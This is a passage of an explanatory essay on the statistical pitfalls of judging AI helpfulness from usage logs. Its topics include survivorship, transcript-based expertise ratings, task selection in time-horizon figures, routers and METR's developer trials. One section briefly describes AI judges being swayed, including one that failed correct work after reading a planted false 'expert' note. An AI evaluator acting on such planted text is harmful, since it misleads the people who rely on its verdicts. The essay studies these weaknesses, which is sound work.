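| 13% | 3 − 0.2 × 3 = 2.4 points |
| 25% | 3 − 0.2 × 15 = 0 points |
| 40% | 3 − 0.2 × 30 = −3 points |

Nobody knows which row of the table is right. Even with every relevant factor measured, the R-squared couldn't reach 100%, because some conversations fail by luck. Oster suggests using 1.3 times the R-squared of the regression with controls, which gives the 13% row. She chose that multiple because at least 90% of the randomised results she collected from leading economics journals would survive it. Only about 45% of the non-randomised results would.

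Based on the 13% figure, hidden factors would have to distort the gap five times as strongly as the task controls did to remove it entirely. This assumes that hidden factors behave like tasks, and Anthropic's regressions give a reason to doubt that. Adding the model, the country and the type of use raised the gap from 3 points to 4, so even the recorded factors don't all change the gap in the same direction.

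An estimate can also be stable because the controls are poor. Oster gives the example of education and wages, where two separate kinds of ability, one of which varies much more between people than the other, make people both better educated and better paid. If a researcher can measure only the kind that varies little, controlling for it will barely change the estimate, even if education has no effect on wages. R-squared will also barely change, which is the warning sign. Oster examined 27 well-cited papers that relied on stable estimates, and only two mentioned the change in R-squared.

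Looking at R-squared doesn't always help, though. In the example with 1,000 new users, suppose that tasks differ greatly in difficulty but the weaker and stronger users bring the same mix. Controlling for the task will then explain a lot of the variation in success without changing the 4.5-point gap. Because the recorded factors don't reduce the gap, Oster's correction won't either, and the estimate will stay at 4.5 points even though the true effect of practice is zero. Skill explains only about 5% of the variation in that example, but it alone determines who leaves.

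Oster's original version of the method also assumes that the hidden factors are unrelated to the controls. In usage logs they are very likely related, because skilled people choose different tasks and different models. *Assessing Omitted Variable Bias when the Controls are Endogenous* (2022) proposes an alternative for such cases. Even the direction of the correction can be unreliable. *The Effect of Omitted Variables on the Sign of Regression Coefficients* (2022) re-examined a factory study that had used Oster's method to judge whether its estimates were too high, and found that the conclusion did not hold up.

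The stability of the account-age estimate is little evidence about survivorship, because the method works best when the recorded factors are a rough sample of all the factors that matter. Whether someone quits depends on factors that a single week's log doesn't contain.

### Following everyone who signs up

The missing study would follow the same users from their first day, including those who quit, with the model held fixed.

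A company with old logs could easily check part of this. Anthropic could take everyone who signed up in one month, see who was still active six months later, and compare the two groups' success in their first month. In the example without learning, those who later stayed would already have succeeded 74.5% of the time in that month, and those who later left 64.4%. If the real figures looked like that, survivorship would explain the gap. If both groups had started at 70% and those who stayed had climbed to 74.5%, learning would be a much better explanation. Luck would distort the result somewhat, because some people quit after a few unlucky failures, which makes the early record of those who stay look better than their real skill.

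Measuring how much people improve with practice is harder because the models change. A single week's data at least compares people using the same generation of models. When a study follows one person for six months, practice and calendar time increase together, so a better model in month four looks just like learning. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, followed individual employees and found that their output rose as they adopted new AI tools. Following individuals avoids mistaking differences between employees for changes in one employee's output, but it can't show how practice with an unchanged tool would have affected that output.

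Comparing newcomers from different months could help. If August's newcomers succeed at a rate 4 percentage points higher than February's newcomers did at first, and the February group has since improved by 6 points, the extra 2 points might come from learning. But this works only if the two groups were alike when they joined, and a large advertising campaign can easily change who signs up.

A better design would keep one model available, unchanged, to a random share of new users for the whole period, and use one fixed version of the judge to score their conversations. The result would apply to practice with that model but might not carry over to the next one. Zhu and colleagues found that 246 people who moved from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 began to vary their phrasing again, almost as if they were new users.

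Anthropic now has some of the data needed to tell whether people improve with practice or the better users stay. Its *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) draws on conversations sampled every day instead of during a single week, and links about 9,700 survey respondents to as many as 20 of their sessions each. But those sessions come from only a few weeks, and the analysis leaves out anyone with fewer than five sessions, which would exclude many people about to quit.

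People who have left produce no more data, so a log alone can't show whether they would have improved by staying. A company could find out by inviting a random half of its newcomers to keep practising, perhaps for a small payment, and later giving everyone in both halves the same tasks, including those who had stopped using the product.

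## Expert users of Claude Code: when skill and success are read from one transcript

Account age is a crude measure of skill, but it doesn't depend on how a conversation goes. Measuring skill more directly usually requires an AI classifier to infer it from what the user wrote. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) took this approach with Claude Code, a programming agent that reads a user's files, edits code and runs commands. The study covers about 400,000 sessions by 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026, and finds that people who know their subject succeed more often. But Claude judged both the user's skill and the session's success from the same transcript, so a session that happened to go well may have made its user look like an expert.

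### How Anthropic rated users and sessions

Claude rated each user's expertise on a five-point scale from novice to expert, based on how precisely they gave directions, what they asked Claude to verify, and whether they tended to correct Claude or Claude tended to correct them. The rating applies only to the task at hand. An accountant who has never used Python counts as an expert if they can say exactly which reconciliation rules a script must enforce and spot the case it gets wrong, while a senior engineer asking a first question about the programming language Rust counts as a beginner.

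For judged success, a classifier used the whole transcript to rate whether the person had succeeded, partly succeeded or failed at what they set out to do. The analysis leaves out the 7.7% of sessions with no clear goal. Verified success also requires at least one hard sign of success in the transcript, such as passing tests, a commit that matches the work, or the user confirming that it worked. "Verified" is a strong word for this, because Claude may have written the tests itself and nobody checked whether anyone went on to use the code.

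Records from outside the transcript can suggest less success than the transcript does. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar et al., 2026) collected almost 18,000 coding sessions from public software projects, and Anthropic's study drew many of its examples from these sessions. An AI judge gave 87.5% of the sessions a success score of at least 50 out of 100, but only 59% of the agents' code ended up in users' commits.

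Anthropic compared sessions that had the same kind of work, estimated value, month and subject, and separated software workers from everyone else. It counted a session as troubled if the transcript showed clear evidence of failure, such as errors, failed tests, repeated attempts or a dissatisfied user.

| Outcome | Users rated novice | Users rated higher |
|---|---|---|
| Verified success, all sessions | 15% | 28–33% (intermediate and up) |
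| At least partial success, all sessions | 77% | 91–92% (intermediate and up) |
| Verified success, troubled sessions | 4% | 15% (expert) |
| At least partial success, troubled sessions | 60% | 80–81% (intermediate and up) |
| Failed with no code written, troubled sessions | 19% | 5–7% (all other levels) |

Occupation mattered much less. Software workers reached verified success in about 30% of their sessions and people in other occupations in about 26%.

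### The case that knowing the subject matters

The gap between experts and other users remained when Anthropic compared similar tasks, which suggests that experts didn't succeed more often simply because they brought easier ones. It appeared under both strict and loose measures of success, and in troubled sessions, where knowing the subject should help people get Claude back on track. Software workers did only slightly better than others, so Anthropic credits knowledge of the subject rather than programming ability.

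The study also checked its classifiers. More than 90% of the sessions that Claude labelled as creating or changing code showed code changes in the telemetry, and the classifiers agreed with a strong reference model on most sessions.

In a typical expert session, Claude took 12 actions and produced 3,200 words of output per prompt, compared with 5 actions and 600 words in a novice session. That is 140% more actions and over 400% more words. With controls, each step up the scale added only 9% to the actions and 13% to the words, or about 41% and 63% over the four steps from novice to expert. Most of the raw difference therefore seems to come from the task, the model and the other factors in the regression.

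The study controls for Claude model family in its output regression, but doesn't list the model among its controls for success. If experts choose stronger models more often, part of their greater success is due to the model.

Anthropic says expertise "amplifies" effective use of Claude Code. A higher success rate among experts isn't enough to show this, because the log contains no sessions without Claude.

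### How success can make a user look like an expert

Suppose two equally skilled people ask Claude to fix the same bug. The first gets a working fix and gives a clear next instruction. The second happens to get a fix that fails and guesses wrongly at the cause, and Claude corrects them. The rater treats that correction as a sign of a novice, and the session is also more likely to end in failure. Rated skill and success will then be correlated across the two sessions, even though the users are equally skilled.

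This can affect the averages. Suppose skill has no effect in 1,000 sessions, 30% of them succeed, and the rater calls the user an expert in 60% of the successes and 40% of the failures.

| Rating | Successes | Failures | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 180 | 280 | 180 ÷ 460 = 39% |
| Not expert | 120 | 420 | 120 ÷ 540 = 22% |

"Experts" lead by 17 points, and the whole lead comes from the way the rater assigned the label.

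The 60% and 40% are invented, so the example shows that the bias is possible, not how large it is in the Claude Code data. But we can calculate how large it would have to be to explain the whole gap. In the example, there are 1.5 experts for every non-expert among the successes and 0.67 among the failures, a ratio 2.25 times as high among the successes. For equally skilled users to produce the study's 15% and 28%, the ratio of intermediate to novice ratings would have to be about 2.2 times as high among successes. For the 4% and 15% in troubled sessions, the ratio of expert to novice ratings would have to be about 4.2 times as high. The rater would have to choose "expert" over "novice" about two thirds of the time after a success and one third of the time after a failure. The outcome would have to influence the ratings very strongly, and knowing the subject surely helps at least a little,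 so some of the gap is probably real.

The bias could also run the other way. Correcting Claude makes a user look like an expert, but users can only do so when Claude has made a mistake. The study also counts a user's objections as evidence of failure. If experts object more because they notice more mistakes, their sessions will look less successful than they were, and the measured gap will be too small.

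Verified success also overlaps with the expertise rating because asking Claude to run the tests can raise a user's rating, and passing tests count as verification. Suppose everybody's work is right 40% of the time, but experts have Claude test it in 75% of sessions and novices in 35%. Experts will reach verified success 30% of the time and novices 14%, even though their work is equally good. This can't explain the whole result, since novices also trail on partial success, which doesn't require tests. But the similar gaps across measures support the result less than they seem to, because Claude judged every success measure from the same transcript it used to rate expertise.

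People who give up early also have little time to show what they know. Anthropic's *AI fluency index*, which looks for signs of skill in Claude conversations, found an average of 2.67 signs besides the refinement itself in conversations where users refined the work over several exchanges, and 1.33 in the others. An expert who quits after two messages could easily be mistaken for a novice, and this error may affect the gap in abandoned sessions more than most other results.

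Knowing how a session ended might also sway a rater's judgment of the user's expertise. AI judges can be easy to influence. In an example from *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026), a judge confirmed that all 200 rows of a database had moved correctly, then failed the work because a false note from an "expert" had called it faulty. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026), ratings shifted when a judge saw earlier scores, and an explicit warning did not reduce the shift in the one case where the researchers tried it. Neither paper tested whether a successful ending raises a user's expertise rating, but their results make it plausible.

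The checks in the Claude Code study are inconclusive. Telemetry can confirm that code changed, but it contains no independent measure of expertise. A reference model that reads the same transcript ending may make the same mistake. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) warns that agreement between AI judges does not remove a bias they share. For example, the judges' ratings of a text's wordiness correlated at 0.87 with its length, compared with 0.44 for human raters.

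### Rating skill before the outcome

A rater that sees only the opening prompt can't be influenced by what happens later. In the example with 1,000 sessions, both groups would then succeed 30% of the time. Some labels in SWE-chat were already assigned without using anything that came later. Baumann and colleagues had one classifier use only the prompt to label what the user wanted, and another use the prompt and the conversation before it to decide whether the prompt was an objection. The main text of the Claude Code study doesn't describe an expertise rating based only on the opening prompt.

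An opening prompt may contain few clues to expertise, though, and a noisier rating makes a real gap look smaller. Suppose experts succeed 35% of the time and novices 25%, the two groups are equally large, and ratings based on the opening prompt put 75% of each group in the right category. The measured rates will be 32.5% and 27.5%, half the true gap. An analyst who saw the gap fall from 10 points to 5 might wrongly conclude that contamination had caused half of the original gap.

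A company could measure the contamination directly by editing transcripts. It could take a real session, keep the user's messages the same, and make two versions, one where the final tests pass and one where they fail. If Claude rates the user's skill higher in the first version, the ending must be the reason.

Rating people on their earlier sessions and comparing their success in later ones would remove the circularity here, as it would in CollabSkill's skill scores. The earlier sessions would need to cover the same subject, since a Rust beginner may be an expert in Python. The study has fewer than two sessions per person on average, so the company would have to use its fuller logs. Even then, some causes of failure last for months, and a user who always works on the same badly documented program may look unskilled in every session.

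Measures of skill from outside the log avoid this problem too. An employer could report each user's years of experience in the subject, or users could take a short test before they start. These measures are less specific than a rating of the task, and users who agree to a test may differ from those who don't.

Outside researchers may be able to run some of these checks. In a pilot, Anthropic let METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, have Claude answer its questions about roughly 250,000 Claude Code conversations from April and May 2026. Researchers could also re-rate the public sessions in SWE-chat, but that dataset leaves out sessions in which the user discarded all of the agent's work, so if novices give up more often, many of their failures will be missing. Baumann and colleagues calculate that the average success score would fall from 73 to 59 if 20% of all sessions were missing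 and deserved a zero.

A clean measure of skill would still leave errors in the verdicts on success. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) corrects for these with a sample that people have also labelled:

corrected success rate = (judged rate − share of failures passed) ÷ (share of successes passed − share of failures passed)

If a judge passes 90% of real successes and 30% of real failures, a judged success rate of 60% implies a true rate of (60 − 30) ÷ (90 − 30) = 50%. For Claude Code, this correction would need separate error rates for experts and novices, in case the judge is more likely to pass the same work when the user is confident and precise. Reliable human labels for estimating those rates may be hard to get. Anthropic warns that the sessions may be too long and complex for people to judge accurately.

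### Why the occupation gap is less exposed

Claude inferred each user's occupation from clues such as file names, the project information it loads at the start, documents like contracts or clinical data, and the user's vocabulary. Anthropic told it not to treat programming as evidence that someone was a programmer. Most of these clues exist before Claude does any work, so luck during the session should have little effect on them. Among sessions that produced code, software workers reached verified success 34% of the time and others 29%, while 89% and 88% reached at least partial success.

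The true gap may be larger, because mistakes about occupation make the groups look more alike. If a fifth of the people in each group belong in the other, a measured gap of 5 points would mean a true gap of about 8 points. Claude also couldn't infer an occupation in about 30% of sessions.

Differences in how people communicate can affect the comparison too. Managers had the highest rate of verified success, slightly above software workers, and Anthropic suggests that they may be more likely to tell Claude when they get what they asked for. People also choose whether to use Claude Code. A lawyer who chooses to is probably more comfortable with software than most lawyers, so the small gap is weak evidence about how well others in the same occupation would do.

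## Judging what a model can do from the tasks people give it

People choose which tasks to give an assistant, and often which model to use, so a usage log contains only work that somebody thought worth trying. Anthropic and OpenAI publish success rates on real work, sorted by how long the work would take a person. Unlike test scores, these rates also depend on which tasks people chose to hand over.

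### Two hours on a test, 19 hours in real use

METR's main measure of a model is its time horizon, the length of task that the model completes with a 50% success rate. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) sets out the method. Researchers time skilled people on a fixed set of tasks, run the model on the same tasks, and fit a curve that relates the model's success to the human times. The horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%.

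Anthropic made a similar calculation from its November 2025 usage data. Claude estimated how long a person would have needed for each request and judged whether the request had succeeded. Anthropic then fitted a straight line to the results for different occupational tasks. The model was Claude Sonnet 4.5, which newer models have long since surpassed.

| Source | Task length at 50% success |
|---|---|
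| METR's fixed tasks | About 2 hours |
| Anthropic's API | About 3.5 hours |
| Claude.ai | About 19 hours |

Success rates fell only slowly as tasks got longer. The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts AI productivity forecasts in half* reports a success rate of roughly 60% for API tasks under one hour and about 45% for tasks over five hours.

Users' choice of tasks can flatten the line in this way. For example, a model might succeed on 90% of the tasks that suit it and 20% of the others. Suppose 80% of one-hour tasks suit it, but only 30% of eight-hour tasks do. Users can often tell which tasks don't suit the model, and they give it only a quarter of those.

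| Tasks | One hour | Eight hours | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| A random sample | 76% | 41% | 35 points |
| The tasks users bring | 86% | 64% | 22 points |

More of the long tasks are unsuitable, so users hold back more of them, and the success rate rises most where it was lowest. In the random sample, the model falls below 50% before eight hours. In the log it is still well above. People can also flatten the line from the other end if they do quick, easy jobs themselves and bring only the short ones that have them stuck. (Task choice can affect experiments too, as when developers withheld tasks from a METR trial.)

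The three figures also differ for other reasons. On Claude.ai, a person can split a long job into steps and correct the model along the way, so the 19-hour figure reflects the work of both. The API figure comes from single exchanges and is much closer to METR's. METR's tasks also come from software, whereas Claude's users ask for help with a wider range of work, including lesson plans and investment memos.

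A small error in judging success would also shift these estimates. On the API line, success falls by about 3 percentage points for each extra hour of task length. If Claude overstated the success rate by 5 points, correcting it would move the 50% point from 3.5 hours to about 2, the same as METR's. The Claude.ai line seems to fall by only about 1 point an hour, so the same correction would move its 50% point from 19 hours to roughly 14.

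None of this makes the 19-hour figure wrong as a description of what happened on Claude.ai. But someone who picks a 19-hour job at random and gives the whole job to the model should expect it to fail much more than half the time.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that capabilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. A fixed test needs tasks long enough for the best models to fail, and someone has to spend days doing each task to find out how long it takes. Field data avoid that work, so they become more tempting as models improve.

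### From 23% to 46% at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (18 November 2026) looks at tasks that the company's researchers delegate to coding agents and estimates how often the agents finish them without human help.

| Time a person would need | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success also varied greatly by type of work. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of the time at writing code for running and serving models. As EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports, OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed what they assign to agents, so the rise doesn't by itself show that agents became more capable.

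The mix of these two types of work could change the overall success rate even if the agents never improved. If researchers delegated nothing else and monitoring made up 10% of the tasks, the overall rate would be 0.1 × 79 + 0.9 × 25 = 30%. If monitoring grew to 40%, the rate would rise to 47%.

The mix of tasks can also hide progress. If the agents improve by 15 points at both types of work, to 94% and 40%, while monitoring shrinks from 40% of the tasks to 10%, the overall rate falls from 47% to 45%. The agents then look slightly worse even though they have improved at both types of work.

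There is evidence of shifts toward both easier and harder tasks. OpenAI's earlier *Research acceleration* (September 2026) sorted the text the company's agents produced by type of work. Research and infrastructure code dominated in January and had grown by August, but technical help and monitoring runs had also increased notably. Agents do very well at monitoring runs, so a growing share of them would have raised the success rate. Researchers were also delegating longer and more high-level tasks, which would have lowered it. Sorting tasks into time bands removes some of this second effect, but a three-hour task in October could still be harder than a three-hour task in March.

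In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) show how quickly the mix can change among users outside the company. They sampled 0.1% of individual accounts on Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, whose owners allowed their data to be used for training. They used a classifier to estimate how long each request would take an experienced person.

| Users who sent at least one such task in the month | December 2025 | May 2026 |
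|---|---|---|
| 1 hour or more | 35.4% | 70.2% |
| 8 hours or more | 2.1% | 25.6% |

These figures are based on each user's longest task, so they would rise even if people just sent more requests with the same mix of tasks. If 1% of all requests are eight-hour tasks, a user who sends 10 requests a month has about a 10% chance of sending at least one, and a user who sends 30 has a 26% chance. But more activity can't easily explain both rows of the table. If users were all alike, each would have to send about 2.8 times as many requests to produce the increase in the first row, and about 14 times as many to produce the increase in the second. Very long tasks have therefore almost certainly become a larger share of requests.

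OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* links this shift to improvements in Codex. If that is right, people give a better model harder tasks, and its success rate may hardly change. The length of the tasks people attempt is then itself a rough sign of progress, though it also depends on their habits and workplaces. Codex produced 99.8% of the text that OpenAI's own staff got from Codex and ChatGPT combined, but only 16.5% of the text that individual users got from the two. Johnston and colleagues point out that such large differences wouldn't arise if adoption depended only on what the model can do.

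A good deal of OpenAI's rise from 23% to 46% is probably real improvement. In the example with two types of work, moving 30% of all tasks from one of the worst types to one of the best added only 16 points, while OpenAI's figure rose by 23. Tests with clearly defined tasks also show fast progress. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), METR found that Anthropic's benchmark results were improving at 1.9 times their historical rate. But researchers may also have learned which tasks to hand over, as longer-standing Claude users perhaps have, and the published figures don't show how much of the rise came from each.

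The labels add some uncertainty. In September, OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome its classifier couldn't determine. If a reported success rate of 46% left out a quarter of the tasks, the true rate could be anywhere from about 35% to 60%. The September success rates also included tasks where a person had stepped in, which happened in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. OpenAI changed its method for the November report, so the two months' figures aren't comparable.

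OpenAI could remove much of the effect of the changing task mix by applying October's success rates for each type of work to March's mix. In the example where agents never improve, this correctly gives 30% for both months. This adjustment can't account for researchers choosing easier tasks within a type.

Rerunning the March tasks with the October agents would also correct for that. Reruns don't suit conversations, but they could work here because OpenAI's measure counts only work done without help. The company would have to restore the code and data to their March state, which seems practical for coding tasks but much less so for monitoring a training run that finished months ago.

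Another option is to measure the AI's share of all work instead of its success rate on delegated tasks. Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. The Rundown AI explains that Anthropic's index weights tasks by human working time and that "leading" means doing most of a task from a broad prompt under supervision. If researchers stopped delegating the tasks that agents fail at, OpenAI's success rate would rise, but the share of all work that Claude leads would not. Anthropic's figure has a different weakness because it relies partly on Claude's own ratings.

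### Who gets the stronger model

Users' tendency to choose different models for different tasks also distorts comparisons between models available at the same time. On Claude.ai, users chose Opus for 34% of software developer tasks and 12% of tutor tasks, but some of that gap probably reflects which users have paid accounts. Among paid accounts, which can use every class of model, Anthropic found that users still chose Opus more often for computing and mathematical tasks (55%) than for educational ones (45%).

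Users also choose Opus more often for more valuable work. For every extra $10 in the hourly wage of people who normally do a task, the share of conversations using Opus rises by 1.5 percentage points on Claude.ai and 2.8 points on the API. Opus therefore gets more of the hard tasks. Anthropic suggests that some people switch to it because they notice that it does better, while others save it for demanding work to stay within their usage limits.

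Automatic routers can do the same. For example, a router that receives 1,000 hard prompts and 1,000 easy ones might send 80% of the hard prompts and 20% of the easy ones to a large model, and the rest to a small one.

| Model | Successes on hard prompts | Successes on easy prompts | Raw average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 480 of 800 (60%) | 190 of 200 (95%) | 67% |
| Small | 80 of 200 (40%) | 720 of 800 (90%) | 80% |

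The large model is better at both kinds of prompt, yet its average is 13 points lower.

Inverse probability weighting corrects this by giving each prompt a weight of one divided by the chance that it would go to the model that answered it. A hard prompt had an 80% chance of going to the large model, so each hard prompt that model answered counts as 1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25 prompts. An easy prompt had a 20% chance, so each easy prompt it answered counts as 5. For the small model, each hard prompt counts as 5 and each easy prompt as 1.25.

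Large model: (480 × 1.25 + 190 × 5) ÷ 2,000 = 77.5%

Small model: (80 × 5 + 720 × 1.25) ÷ 2,000 = 65%

These are the success rates each model would have had if it had answered all 2,000 prompts. The large model now leads by 12.5 points, halfway between its 20-point lead on hard prompts and its 5-point lead on easy ones. This lead depends on the mix of prompts, and would be 6.5 points if only a tenth of them were hard.

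### A second chance to get it right

The weights are only as accurate as the probabilities used to compute them. An analyst who wrongly assumed that every prompt had a 50% chance of going to each model would get 67% and 80% again.

Doubly robust estimation adds a second safeguard. The analyst first predicts how a model would do on every prompt, including those it never received, and then uses the weights to correct the predictions:

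estimate = average prediction + (sum of weighted errors ÷ number of prompts)

For each prompt the model answered, the error is the actual result minus the prediction. A crude prediction might be that the large model succeeds on 67% of both hard and easy prompts. The model actually has 56 fewer successes than predicted on hard prompts and 56 more on easy ones. The correct weights are 1.25 for hard prompts and 5 for easy ones, so the weighted errors add up to −56 × 1.25 + 56 × 5 = 210. Dividing by 2,000 prompts gives 10.5 percentage points, and adding that to the predicted 67% gives 77.5%, the correct answer.

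| Predictions for the large model | Assumed chance of getting the large model | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong (67% for every prompt) | Right (80% and 20%) | 77.5% |
| Right (60% and 95%) | Wrong (50% for every prompt) | 77.5% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 67% |

The estimate is right if either ingredient is right. Frauen and colleagues recommend a related method, double machine learning. It uses flexible prediction models for both ingredients, so the analyst doesn't have to guess how a prompt's wording affects its difficulty.

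But the two ingredients are often both wrong, because an analyst usually estimates them from the same log. If the log doesn't record what made a prompt hard, both estimates will be wrong, as in the last row. Frauen and colleagues consider it an open question whether the prompt and the other logged information are enough.

### When one model never gets the hard prompts

All of these methods need overlap, meaning that every kind of prompt has some chance of going to each model. If the router sent every hard prompt to the large model, the log would contain no evidence of how the small model handles them. The small model succeeds on 90% of easy prompts, but its success rate on hard ones could be anywhere from 0 to 100%. If half of all prompts are hard, its overall success rate could be anywhere from 45% to 95%. A statistical model will still produce an estimate, but only by assuming that hard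 prompts resemble easy ones in some way.

Very low probabilities are almost as bad. If 1% of the hard prompts went to the small model, it would answer about ten of them, and each would count as 100. A single lucky success would add 5 points to its overall estimate. Analysts often cap the largest weights, which makes the estimate steadier but brings back some of the bias. They can also leave out prompts that nearly always go to one model and report a result for the rest. This makes the limits of the data clearer, but the omitted prompts may be the ones a buyer cares about most.

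Overlap shrinks in long agent sessions where a router chooses a model at every step. If each of ten steps has an even chance of going to the large model, only one session in 1,024 will use it throughout. To compare models over whole sessions, it's much better to choose one model at the start of each session and keep it.

### Why the router should record its odds

A company that runs its own router can store the probability it used for each prompt. This is more useful than a long list of extra controls because, among prompts with the same probability, the choice of model is random. For example, among prompts with an 80% chance of going to the large model, those that went to the small one differ from the rest only by chance, as in a randomised trial.

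To use controls, the analyst has to think of everything that influenced the user's choice of model and find it in the log. Controlling for topic or length won't distinguish between two people who both type "fix this bug", even if one of them picks Opus because they know the program is a mess.

*Estimating Causal Effects from Data Generated by Stochastic Algorithms* (Athey, Imbens and Ji, 2026) describes such random choices as tiny experiments that run all the time. It notes that technology companies don't routinely store the probabilities, because calculating them takes a lot of computation when there are many items to choose from. A router that chooses between five models avoids this problem because it has only five probabilities to calculate.

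Their own method extends to the content of replies, which can vary endlessly. A company would store one reply that the user could have received but didn't, along with how likely it was relative to the real one. An analyst could then estimate, for example, whether people do better with friendlier replies as the model actually writes them. But friendly replies may also be longer, and the estimate would then include the effect of the extra length.

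Stored probabilities help only if models were assigned to prompts partly at random. Many routers follow fixed rules, so every probability is 0 or 1, and when a user picks from a menu, nobody knows the probability. A company can fix this by sending a small share of prompts to a randomly chosen model.

Randomising 5% of 200,000 prompts like those in the example would give each model 5,000. The estimated lead of the large model would then be about 12.5 points, with a standard error of 0.9. The raw comparison of all 200,000 has a standard error of only 0.2, but it puts the large model 13 points behind, which is wrong by 25 points.

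Randomising would send some hard prompts to the small model and some easy ones to the large model, but this would lower the overall success rate by only about 0.1 percentage points, or one extra failure for every 900 prompts. A company could exclude medical questions or other risky requests, though the result would then not apply to them. Randomising is more awkward for the menu on Claude.ai, since users who have chosen Opus expect to get it. Anthropic could instead randomise the default model and compare users by the default they were given, whether or not they changed it.

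### A model at its best, on a normal day and at its worst

Weighted field data can be a good measure of how models typically do on the work people currently give them. That is what most buyers want to know, provided their own work is similar. The data doesn't cover jobs that nobody delegates.

Field data only partly show the limits of what a model can do. One properly checked success proves that the model can do a task, at least with that user's help. A failure proves much less, because the user may have left out a file or explained the job badly. The hardest tasks also need the most careful checking. If a model succeeds on 1% of them and an AI judge wrongly passes 5% of the failures, about five in six of the successes the judge reports will be false. To find the model's limits, researchers need to choose the tasks themselves, give the model every reasonable advantage and check the results.

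Usage logs are weak evidence that serious failures are rare, though they can reveal new kinds of failure because they contain strange requests that no test designer would have thought of. Even if 3,000 sessions contain no serious failures, the true rate could still be as high as about one in 1,000. People also tend not to give the model work where a mistake would have serious consequences, and the classifier will miss any mistake that is discovered only after the session ends. If users start trusting the model with riskier work, the old failure rate may no longer apply.

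## METR's developer trials: when people avoid the comparison group

Usage logs record only what people do with an assistant, so measuring the assistance effect requires people who will work without one. METR, the nonprofit behind the time-horizon tests, has tried this twice with software developers. The first trial went largely as planned, but by the second, many developers disliked working without AI so much that they withheld some tasks or refused to take part.

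### The early-2025 trial

In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) paid 16 developers $150 an hour to work on large open-source projects they knew well. Each developer listed real tasks the project needed, such as bug fixes and new features, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then used a simulated coin flip to decide, for each task, whether the developer could use AI. When AI was allowed, developers could use any tool or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, and Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

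The 246 tasks took two hours on average. They took 19% longer when developers could use AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and after finishing they still estimated a 20% cut. Outside experts also predicted a cut, with economists expecting 39% and machine learning experts 38%.

Becker and colleagues examined 20 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence that five contributed. Many of these were specific to the setting, and they warned against applying the result to other kinds of work or to future models. Much better models have since replaced the ones in the trial, so the 19% slowdown is now a historical result. The gap between developers' beliefs and the measured result still matters, because developers' beliefs caused problems for the second trial.

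### Why each developer worked both ways

Suppose Farah finishes a typical task in one hour and Gus needs three. If only Farah used AI, tasks with AI would take a third as long as tasks without it, even if the AI had no effect. In METR's design, both do some tasks with AI and some without. If AI makes tasks 20% longer, Farah's take 1.2 hours instead of 1 and Gus's take 3.6 instead of 3. The ratio is 1.2 for both, so the difference in their skill doesn't affect it.

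User fixed effects in a usage log also compare people with themselves, but people can still take their harder tasks to the AI. The coin flip prevents this because developers describe each task before they know whether they may use AI for it.

Each developer did only about 15 tasks, so the harder ones could still fall mostly on one side by chance. METR used the developers' own forecasts to reduce this noise. In simplified form, the regression is

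log of time taken = constant + weight × log of forecast time + AI effect × (1 if AI was allowed, 0 if not) + noise

As in any trial, the result is an average over the people and tasks that enter it, and random assignment does not affect which ones enter.

### The second trial

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, describe a follow-up that began in August 2025 with newer tools. It had 57 developers, of whom ten came from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reports these changes in task time when developers could use AI:

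| Trial and developers | Change in task time | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025, all 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Late 2025, 10 returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Late 2025, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

An 18% cut in time would let a developer finish about 22% more of these tasks per hour, but both late-2025 intervals include zero. Six of the original developers didn't return, so part of the change from +19% to −18% in the first two rows could be due to which developers came back. Comparing the same ten people in both trials would remove that problem, and METR has released both datasets.

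METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says the new data suggest that recent models cause "material acceleration". METR is more cautious in its fuller account of the trial. It thinks developers were probably faster with AI by early 2026, but it bases this partly on what participants told it, and it calls its data only very weak evidence of how much the effect had grown.

### How developers avoided working without AI

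Some developers never joined the trial, and a growing share of those METR approached said they would not want to do half their work without AI, even if they were paid and chose the tasks. The trial therefore missed the developers who expected the most from AI and who may also use it the most.

Others joined but didn't submit all their tasks. In METR's surveys, 30 to 50% of developers said they had kept some back because they didn't want to do them without AI. One said they avoided issues that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand.

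METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which could produce this behaviour by itself. If the coin flip assigns the developer with the 20-hour task to work without AI, they must work 18 extra hours. Those hours would earn $2,700 at the old rate and $900 at the new one. Someone who wants at least $100 an hour for tedious work would have submitted the task to the first trial and withheld it from the second, even if AI had not improved. Based on its interviews, METR believes that higher expectations of AI were the main cause and the pay cut a lesser one. Because the two changed together, the trial can't separate their effects.

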